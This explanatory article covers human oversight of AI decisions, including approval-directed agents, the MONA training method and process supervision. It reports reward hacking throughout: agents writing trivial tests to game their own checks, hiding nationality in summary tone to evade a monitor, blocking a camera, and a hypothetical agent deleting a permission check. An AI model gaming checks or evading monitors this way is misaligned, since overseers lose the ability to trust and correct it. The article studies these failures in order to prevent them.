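# Careful human evaluation of individual AI decisions, and what it costs

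## What it means to judge a single AI decision in depth

In careful human evaluation, a person supervises an AI system by investigating one of its decisions for minutes, hours or longer and recording a verdict. Developers can use the verdict to train the system, measure how good it is, or decide whether it may go ahead. The reviewer only needs to be able to tell how good the work is, given enough time, even if the system does that work better than the reviewer could. People usually can do this for many things AI systems now produce, such as software changes, spreadsheets and reports.

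An AI system makes far more decisions in a day than anyone could investigate, so most of its supervision consists of fast or automatic verdicts, such as a user's judgment at a glance, a test suite's result, or a score from a small model. The overseer is the person, aided by whatever tools they use, whose verdict is the standard for checking these.

### How a model learns from verdicts

An AI system has a policy, a rule that takes in a situation and puts out a decision. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, which takes in the temperature and switches the heating on or off. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the decision is what the model writes next, which may be an answer, a command or a whole program. Developers often call the system itself "the policy". A language model's decisions involve some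 chance, so the same request can yield different answers, and training shifts their probabilities.

Reinforcement learning trains a model using a number called the reward. Suppose a coding model makes four attempts at the same bug, and a judge gives two of them a 1 and two a 0, for an average of 0.5. The training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. After many thousands of such tasks, the model's policy, or way of choosing what to do, has moved towards whatever earns high scores. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of *r(s, a)*, where *s* is the situation, *a* is the decision and *r(s, a)* is the reward. The designers' wishes enter that expression only through *r*, so the training can't pick up anything *r* leaves out.

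The reward can come from a program. Lambert describes the usual arrangement for code, in which a solution earns 1 if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) and 0 if it fails. When quality is a matter of judgement, developers use human ratings, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People choose the better answer from pairs the model has written, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's score as *r*, because the algorithm needs many more scores than people can supply.

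People compare answers in pairs because humans find it hard to give every output a calibrated and consistent score, as Ji, Qiu and colleagues note in their 2023 survey, *AI Alignment*. The survey reserves the word "label" for a correct answer that an expert attaches to an input, and treats rewards, comparisons and demonstrations as separate kinds of feedback. Writers on oversight tend to use the word more loosely. The online essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* uses "label" for whatever the oversight process produces, whether a reward or a preference. In this broader usage, a label is one recorded verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two options, or a written critique. A label on a decision by the current version of the policy is an on-policy label. Labels become outdated as the policy changes, because it then makes different decisions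 from the ones people judged.

### The unit, the depth and the use

Anyone who sets up careful evaluation has to choose what to judge, how long to spend on it and what the verdict is for.

The unit being judged can be one action (a command that an agent wants to run), one step in a chain of reasoning, or one finished piece of work. The right size depends on where harm could occur. In the discussion under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a reader asked what it would mean to understand a maze-solving AI's left turn apart from its whole plan. The reply was that for a maze it is probably fine to judge where the AI ends up and what it took to get there, since nobody cares about the particular turns and bad side effects are unlikely. But running code on a real machine can itself do damage, so it may be worth judging that single action before the agent takes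 it.

Judging a single AI decision can take anywhere from seconds to days. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is near the long end. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and grading one attempt took a human expert tens of hours. The team therefore worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric that splits the grading into pass-or-fail requirements. They kept splitting until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. This makes each verdict more definite, but the whole job is still long. The rubrics contain 8,316 items, or about 416 per paper, so even at five minutes each, grading one attempt would take nearly 35 hours. Each rubric also took several weeks to write. The team used a language model for the actual grading.

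Judging professional work more commonly takes about an hour. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare finished work from their own fields without being told whether a person or a model had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. An automatic grader that imitated their judgements agreed with them nearly as often, 66% of the time. The experts' time still matters, partly because the grader had their verdicts to learn from, and partly because agreement on ordinary work doesn't guarantee agreement on work from a model that has trained against the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts. The experts' disagreements also show that careful people can be wrong, and that an overseer's verdict is the standard because somebody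 has to supply one.

How much such mistakes matter depends on how the verdict is used. Both of these benchmarks use verdicts for measurement, where a sample of decisions is enough and random errors partly cancel in the average. When verdicts are a training signal, a wrong one pushes the policy slightly in the wrong direction, and if reviewers keep making the same mistake, the policy will learn it. When a verdict is permission to proceed, one mistaken approval lets a harmful action through, and correct verdicts on other actions don't offset it. Delay is also a problem in this case, since the agent may sit idle until the reviewer finishes. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes this latency problem from the throughput problem, where the budget doesn't cover enough labels. Late labels also hurt training if the policy is learning while the reviewers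 work.

### One code change, one hour

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow export function. The agent edits five files, adds two tests and submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone must approve before it becomes part of the main code. A reviewer has to decide how good the change is and whether it does any harm.

A careful reviewer starts with what the change was supposed to do, then reads the code around the edited lines and the other parts of the program that depend on it. The reviewer runs the new version and tries inputs the agent may not have considered. The reviewer also reads the two new tests, because a test that would pass whatever the code did is worthless. The next step is to look for hidden harm. For example, the export may be faster because the agent removed a check on whether the user has permission to see the data. If there is a log of everything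 the agent did, the reviewer can read that too.

Assume that all this takes one hour and that the reviewer's time costs 100 dollars an hour. Both figures are illustrative, and later sections reuse them.

A ten-second glance at the same change costs about 28 cents, so 360 glances cost as much as one careful evaluation. In ten seconds a reviewer can see that the change has a sensible title, a reasonable length and tidy code. An automatic test run takes no human time and is more reliable than a tired reviewer on the behaviour it covers, but it covers only what someone thought to test. Both methods would probably miss the deleted permission check, because the deletion is one line somewhere in five files, and the test suite catches it only if someone has written a test that tries to export data as the wrong user.

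In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, asking each matched questions about code changes written by people and by AI. The most common ground for approving a human-written change was that tests covered the risky behaviour, which 41.0% chose. Only 23.8% chose that for AI-written changes, while 55.2% said they approve those once they can reason through all the critical cases themselves. They also gave more priority to inspecting the tests, checking the context and running the code when AI had written the change. If one part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time, 43.9% would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. Of the 158 who explained why AI changes are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong.

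These reports are people's own accounts of what they do, and the records on GitHub, the main site for shared code, look rather different. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in reasonably popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Other AI agents did most of the reviewing that occurred, and by the study's counts a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of the pull requests.

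In projects that received both kinds of change, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of all the AI changes and 31% of all the human ones, so people do not seem to neglect AI code in particular. The comments differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on AI changes were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix something, compared with under 2% on human changes. The remaining comments include many one-word approvals. Some maintainers presumably read a change closely and merge it without comment, so the figures cannot show how much careful evaluation takes place, but they make it unlikely that an hour per change is the norm.

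### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known statement of the problem, predates coding agents and uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to score highly on how pleased the user would be with the work after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

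Amodei and colleagues used the name "scalable oversight" for the problem of ensuring safe behaviour given only limited access to the true objective. The designer knows the right objective, or can at least find out by asking a person about a particular situation, but cannot ask often. They distinguished this from cases where the designer has written down the wrong objective. With few answers to learn from, the AI may extrapolate badly. For example, a robot cleaning an office should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. Asking people in the office whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but the robot cannot ask about every object it picks up.

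The true objective in this example is the judgment the user would reach after hours of inspection, whether or not the inspection ever takes place. Approval-directed agents, which choose whatever a careful reviewer would approve, are based on the same idea.

A quick check that differs from the true objective in a consistent way does more harm than a noisy one, because training can exploit the difference. A dirt sensor that misfires at random gives a robot nothing to exploit, and its errors average out over enough rooms. But if the sensor can never detect dirt under the rug, the robot can score well by hiding the mess there. Suppose that cleaning a room properly takes 40 minutes and sweeping the mess under the rug takes five. If the robot earns a point for each room that looks clean, it earns 1.5 points an hour by cleaning and 12 by hiding the mess, so training will favour hiding it as soon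 as the robot happens to try it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Side effects go undetected in a similar way. A few hours of inspection would reveal that the robot had broken a vase in its hurry, but a check for visible dirt gives it no reason to be careful. More training makes the problem worse, because the policy gets better at whatever the check measures. Scores stay high or rise while the true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. The deleted permission check in the export function is the same kind of failure, with the test suite in place of the dirt sensor.

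Amodei and colleagues hoped to narrow the gap by using a limited "oversight budget" more efficiently, for example through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward only some of the time. The phrase "scalable oversight" has since spread to work that people might be unable to judge however much time or money they spend. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central case is still the one where people would eventually understand any particular action but cannot spend that long on all of them. On this view, a developer has to set an oversight budget per decision, meaning the average human time or money available for judging each one, and that budget limits how subtle a fault the overseer can catch. A missing permission check is too subtle to catch in ten seconds per change, but a competent reviewer with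 an hour has a fair chance of finding it.

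## Training an AI to choose what a careful reviewer would approve

An AI can try to predict what a reviewer would conclude about a decision and act on that prediction, instead of waiting for the reviewer to spend an hour on it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this design in *Approval directed agents* (2014). In the essay, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Arthur asks a system that understands ordinary language how good Hugh would find the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

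A goal-directed agent instead predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one whose results best fit its goal. If a coding agent's goal is a fast export that passes the tests, it has a reason to delete the permission check. An approval-directed agent would expect a low rating for the deletion, even if nobody had written a goal that mentions permissions, because an hour's review would probably uncover it. It would look for another way to speed up the export. In chess the goal-directed program does better, because it plays whatever wins, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

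The design might be practical because most of Hugh's ratings are hypothetical. One person can oversee many agents, and the imagined review can be longer and more detailed than any real one. For example, Hugh could in principle rate each choice a chess program makes about which lines to explore. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and hindsight.

Arthur still has to learn how Hugh rates actions. A developer can train a reward model on people's ratings of a small sample of actions, but people still have to rate enough examples. Christiano was less comfortable with learning approval from examples than with asking a system that already understood the question. Byrnes (2026), in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, adds that a capable agent might consider billions or trillions of plans, so a learned model would judge nearly all of them in the person's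 place. He asks what happens when the model's judgments differ from the person's. Training an agent hard against such a model risks over-optimisation.

### What the design offers and what it gives up

This approach is attractive partly because nobody has to specify a goal in advance. A goal-directed system that starts with the wrong goal may never correct the mistake by itself. In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent does what its overseer would most approve of, and the overseer can approve of changes to the agent's design.

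Christiano also expects milder failures. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Christiano thinks the agent would do lazy work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might pursue it aggressively and hide the problem. Hugh would soon notice the mistake, unless he had approved of actions that concealed it.

This is plausible for an agent choosing among a few ordinary actions. It is less convincing for one that searches a huge range of actions for the highest rating, because a superficial reviewer would rate a room highly even if the mess were hidden under the rug. Christiano recognised that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. He proposed that the agent's internal steps should also follow Hugh's approval, so that it never searches for such actions. He thought the most important open question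 was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it cares about Hugh's present judgement or his future one. An agent that maximises the rating it will eventually receive has a reason to deceive Hugh, or even to brainwash him. If the present Hugh judges the plan, he will give brainwashing a low rating, however pleased he would be afterwards. Byrnes takes this distinction from the researcher Abram Demski and regards it as the part of the proposal most worth saving. The time Hugh has to think also matters, because years of reflection might change his priorities in unpredictable ways, whereas a few hours at a desk are close to ordinary life.

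Christiano says this approach caps performance at the lower of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. Hugh's ability here includes the extra time and help, so the cap can be well above what he could manage alone in real time.

### The bridge

Even a well-informed reviewer can mislead an agent by rating badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

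Suppose the alternative is a detour, and Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the other. If the bridge is sound, crossing is best. Arthur therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, and drives across. A needless detour and a fatal fall both get 0, so Arthur picks the action most likely to be best.

Hugh can fix this by making the ratings reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a safe crossing earns 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0. Crossing now has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is less than 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour. This works only if the gap between the ratings for a safe crossing and a detour is smaller than 0.01, so Arthur would still cross if Hugh gave the detour 0.95.

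Hugh can also rate the decision by what Arthur knew. He then gives a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, and marks down a lucky gamble. Christiano suggests doing both. Either is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it has considered.

Ordinary labels can also hide how bad a fault is. Under pass-or-fail grading, a slightly clumsy code change and a dangerous one both get a 0. A preference between two answers records which was better but not by how much, so an option that is slightly better 99 times and disastrous once wins 99 of 100 comparisons. A careful reviewer who has spent an hour finding out how bad a fault is should therefore record its severity.

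### MONA: approval for each step

Christiano proposed a design for an agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic because training optimizes each step only for that step's own reward. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer, when setting that reward, considers how useful the step is likely to be later.

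Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. If *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, training chooses the action at that step to maximise the expected value of

*rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …*

up to the end of the task. The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA chooses the action to maximise only

*Iₜ + Aₜ*

where *Iₜ* is the immediate reward and *Aₜ* is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later reward appears in the expression. In practice the team recorded whole tasks, cut each recording into one-step pieces and trained on every piece as if it were a complete task.

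MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a high score for a later one. For example, an agent might weaken a test and later pass it. Ordinary training would reinforce the weakening because it led to the later reward. MONA reinforces that step only if a reviewer approves of it, and a reviewer who doesn't know its purpose will usually find it odd or useless. The reviewer doesn't have to detect the plan, as long as the setup step looks less useful than honest work.

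Rewarding each step is not enough to achieve this. Developers can label the steps of a mathematical solution and still train the agent to maximise the sum of the labels, so early steps again get credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, an ordinary agent could gain by controlling every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent could gain only by controlling its present state and reward. The MONA agent still has an incentive to fool the overseer now, because its present reward includes the overseer's opinion.

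### An agent that writes its own tests

The team's first experiment imitates a developer who must rely on an AI to help check the AI's own work. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for each of a set of short programming problems, then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model marked the tests for validity and correctness, but it had no instruction to check whether they covered the problem. The code's reward was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The team kept separate, better tests to measure true quality. They had to tell the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

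Ordinary training and MONA can favour different tests. The marks for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose, for illustration, that a varied set of tests gets a mark of 0.95 and the agent's code then passes 80% of them, while ten copies of one trivial test get 0.90 and the code passes them all. With no discounting, ordinary training gives the varied tests a total of 0.095 + 0.80 = 0.895 and the trivial ones 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09, so it favours the trivial tests. At the test-writing step, MONA counts only the marks, 0.095 against 0.09, so it favours the varied tests.

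After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the reward they trained on but lower on the separate tests. Both kinds of agent had the same rewards available and tried trivial tests during training.

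In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan questioned how much of this was due to MONA. If trivial tests and varied tests got the same mark, MONA would give the AI no reason to prefer the varied ones. Lindner, one of the MONA team, agreed that the marking model probably somewhat favoured thorough tests despite its instructions, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He argued that this made the marker more like a person, who would also find ten identical tests strange. That seems fair, but the method then depends on the overseer marking the setup step down at least a little.

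The experiment also produced a hack that MONA cannot prevent, in which the code contains a special case for each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. This takes only one step, so there is no later reward to cut off. The team discouraged it with a penalty on long programs. An assistant that flatters its user and a coding agent that deletes the permission check within a single pull request are also using one-step hacks, which only a better review would catch.

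The team replies that single steps are easier to judge. They give an agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, and they are less likely to lead to a situation no reviewer has seen before. A developer can also choose the size of a step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest unit that overseers can evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent that unit may have to be short, because it could do a lot of damage in one long step. With shorter steps, reviewers have to make more judgments for the same amount of the agent's work.

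### Loan decisions and what the reviewer doesn't know

In the second experiment, the agent could hide its reasoning. It read an invented loan application, summarised it, and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The team constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, which was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. A monitoring model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

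Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above 0.4 while incurring almost no penalty from the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned 61,468 dollars and spent 61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the team changed only her nationality, to English, the summary described her as having "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities throughout the data greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores, which shows that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change their scores. The team ran each method five times.

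The experiment shows that ordinary training rewarded a hidden signal that the monitor missed, but it is weaker evidence on whether monitoring leads agents to conceal things. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still used tone. The model seems to have tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start.

The monitor failed because the agent had information about its own summary that the monitor lacked. An overseer can rate an action properly only if they know what the agent knows about it, a difficulty researchers call the informed oversight problem. A better rating scale was enough in the bridge example, where the overseer knew more than the agent, but it does not help when the agent knows more. Spending an hour on the summary might not help much either, since every sentence in it is true and the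 bias shows up only when someone compares many summaries.

Christiano suggested giving Hugh enough time and resources to understand Arthur's thinking, or approving only those changes to Arthur's thinking that Hugh can follow. MONA partly addresses the problem by removing the reward for using hidden knowledge to set up a later step. The agent may know how to signal nationality, but it gets no reward for doing so at the summary stage. It could still exploit hidden knowledge within one step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain its action before the overseer decides, but they warn that this gives it another chance to win approval with a persuasive story.

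### Why the reviewer should not wait for the result

Basing approval on what actually happens can improve on a forecast, but it can also bring back the reward for hacking, even when training is still myopic. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by changing how they calculated approval in the loan experiment. A copy of the model that no longer learned read each summary and made the decision, and the result became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the copy towards the right nationality.

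The overseer may spend thousands of hours researching a step, but should rate it on how good it seems, not on how it turned out. The team describes a range of options. The safest is for the overseer to imagine finishing the task personally and ask whether the step would help. This is restrictive, so the team expects it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the step is assuming the agent will carry on. At the other end of the range, the overseer lets the agent finish and rewards the early steps according to the final score, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

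Giving the overseer a little feedback about real outcomes seems acceptable. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah introduced the method in a blog post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, where a reader worried that agents would learn actions that looked good to the judge and accomplished nothing. Someone recommended in reply that the overseer see the immediate effect of each action. An overseer who had wrongly approved a click on a restaurant's menu link would then see the wrong page and approve going back. For the export function, the reviewer could see that the new code runs but would not wait for next month's customer figures before rating it.

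Outcomes can also influence training through the reviewer's forecasts. Filan raised an argument from the researcher Richard Ngo that a reviewer can be misled by foreseeing a plan's success but not its cause. Suppose an AI proposes an unusual company structure, and the reviewer correctly predicts large profits without seeing that they will come from something shady. The reviewer approves, and training reinforces the first step of a bad plan. A reviewer who foresaw nothing would have given the odd proposal a low rating, and one who understood the whole plan would have rejected it.

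Lindner thought this combination was unlikely in one person but accepted that a prediction market could produce it. In the loan task, for example, traders might spot the hidden nationality, bet on a high score and never say why. He had no general solution. The problem matters for careful evaluation because extra research can move a reviewer from ignorance to this partial knowledge. A reviewer who concludes that a plan will work should therefore be able to explain how.

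### Blocking the camera

The two language-model experiments each had only two steps. For longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. If pushing in one box takes 10 moves, the agent's total reward is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 25, the total is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

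The team calculated approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, so approval rose slightly with each move toward completing the task honestly. When training considered only one step at a time, the agent pushed in a single box. As training took more future steps into account, the agent became more likely to block the camera. The team also added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, training had to consider more future steps for the agent to do the task at all, but even with large errors some setting gave good results without hacking. In another test, the agent began by always blocking the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

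*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) extracts exact figures from the data the team released for a neural-network version. By the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, it hacked 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Ideal approval assumes an overseer who knows the right answer. Heath replaced it with a trained judge, which scored each move by how likely it was to lead to the intended behaviour, minus how likely it was to lead to hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, as the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned judge is safe, because an agent that usually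 fails to push in one box is unlikely to manage a hack that requires pushing in two.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling their limits through the size of a bid, but they always returned to honest competition. Agents trained with MONA competed in the same way, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

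### Good plans the reviewer cannot foresee

MONA blocks plans whose value the overseer can't see, and some of those plans are good. A MONA agent will generally earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, because ordinary training maximises total reward and MONA does not. In the coding experiment, the measured reward was misleading, and the MONA agent did better work despite earning less of it. When the measure is accurate, a lower reward means worse work.

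Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, so an agent that depended on their approval would have had trouble learning it. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that this was the best example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thought some of the programs' opening moves were better examples, since people understood them only after following the play for about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and added that a team of experts debating each move might approve more moves than a single player would.

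A mathematical result gives some reason to expect a MONA agent to surpass its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward an expert would earn by taking over immediately afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on this approval does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. At each step the agent can do what the expert would do, and it chooses a different action only if that action has a higher value. If the expert's usual move leads to an expected reward of 0.6 and another leads to 0.7, the agent takes the other. Such gains, which an agent that only imitated the expert would never make, can accumulate over many steps.

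The proof assumes that the approval is an accurate forecast, so it softens Christiano's cap without removing it. The agent can choose actions the overseer would not have thought of, but it is still limited by the overseer's ability to judge them. Lindner made the same point about research, saying that he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent when he would never have come up with it. Byrnes is more pessimistic about work at the frontier. An AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology may consider ideas in terms its supervisor has never heard of, and a model of that supervisor would produce no useful evaluation of them. Giving the supervisor more time helps only if they can learn the subject in that time.

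The lost performance is one reason Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so they advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare disguised failures and did not trust monitoring to catch them all.

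## Judging work in small steps

MONA requires a judgment of every step an agent takes, but researchers were already judging AI work step by step a few years earlier, mainly to locate mistakes. If a 14-step solution to a maths problem is only marked wrong as a whole, the training algorithm can't identify which step to make less likely, so it makes the good steps less likely along with the bad one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A single step is also easier to check, because the reviewer only has to decide whether one line follows from the lines before it.

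Process supervision judges the steps that lead to a result, and outcome supervision judges only the result.

### One wrong step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of a problem that a model built on GPT-4 got wrong. The problem asked for the average test score in a class of 30 students, where twenty scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. The table shows how the two methods would label a shortened version of the model's solution.

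| Step | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores and divide by the number of students | | correct |
| The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 | | correct |
| This equals 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100 | | wrong |
| So the total is 2,500 | | no label |
| 2,500 ÷ 30 = 83.33 | wrong | no label |

The third line changes one student's 100 to an 80, which makes the total 20 too low. The right total is 2,520 and the right average is 84. The last two lines do correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so it is unclear whether they should count as correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only where the first error occurs because of this ambiguity. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first error, partly to save work. Without an answer key, anyone showing that a solution is wrong has to find its first mistake anyway.

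Outcome supervision can also reward bad reasoning. In a problem from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a fifth of the jellyfish in a tank are large, a third of the large ones change colour under ultraviolet light, and six change colour. A model correctly worked out that 1/15 of all the jellyfish change colour, but then wrote 15 ÷ (1/15) = 90. The left side is actually 225, but the correct calculation for the total, 6 ÷ (1/15), also gives 90. Outcome supervision therefore marks the solution as correct, while process supervision marks its second step as wrong. The faster export function that has lost its permission check is similar, since it passes the tests for a reason nobody would accept.

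### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a language task, using grade-school word problems. They trained one language model to imitate complete solutions written by people, a form of process supervision. They trained another with outcome supervision, using reinforcement learning based only on whether its final answer was right. Each model made 96 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer. The first was wrong on 22.3% of problems and the second on 23.5%, so their final answers were about equally accurate. Outcome supervision also required far less labeling, since it needed only the numerical answer to each problem and not a written solution.

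The models differed more in their reasoning. Raters checked solutions that had reached the right answer and found a mistake in 11.4% of those from the imitating model and 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained one. One of the outcome-trained model's solutions, a calculation about face masks, reached the right total using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". These error rates are rough because the team checked 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed about whether a correct answer rested on a flawed step. But the outcome-trained model did worse whether the team counted only the mistakes both raters agreed on or every mistake either rater reported.

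The team then collected step labels by having annotators compare a model's solution with a reference solution and mark the first major mistake. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, although the problems were at grade-school level. After removing unreliable work, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose among the imitating model's 96 attempts. Wrong answers fell to 14.1% and flawed reasoning to 3.5%.

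A reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 14.8% and 4.4%. Its scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to learn to recognize correct steps than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where a bad step seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction.

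### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, mostly from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful, so the team could decide later how to count them.

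To build a step-scoring model, usually called a process reward model, the team trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the human label at the end of each step. The model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

*score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T*

where *T* is the number of steps. Suppose a solution has five steps with probabilities 0.98, 0.97, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.96. Its score is about 0.26, and the doubtful third step is responsible for nearly all of the loss. Five steps at 0.97 score 0.86. Twenty steps at 0.97 score only 0.54, so the formula slightly penalises long solutions. Taking the lowest step score instead avoids this, and in practice it worked about equally well.

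The team tested the model on 500 problems it had not trained on. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the step-scoring model picked the one it scored highest. The final answer in the chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers did worse, even though it had learned from roughly ten times as many solutions, and the gap widened when there were more solutions to choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams, the step-scoring model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained model 63.8%.

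The comparison was not quite fair, because these two models had learned from different solutions. The team therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of label, using the large step-scoring model in place of human labellers to save money. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. A few step labels gave results similar to those from many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in final answers.

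The choice of solutions to label also mattered. Many wrong solutions contain an obvious blunder, and labeling it teaches the model little. The team preferred to show people solutions that the current step-scoring model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In the small-scale experiment, this selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient, so 10,000 labels on selected solutions would train the model about as well as 26,000 on random ones. However, the method needs an answer key to identify wrong solutions. There is none for the export function, where the nearest substitute would be a failed test or a bug found later.

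In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a post about the work, OpenAI said it hoped the method would prove both more capable and better aligned than outcome supervision, but that nobody knew whether the results would hold outside maths. The results also don't show how well a step-scoring model resists over-optimisation, because Lightman and colleagues used the step scores to choose among finished solutions and never trained the model that wrote the solutions to earn higher scores.

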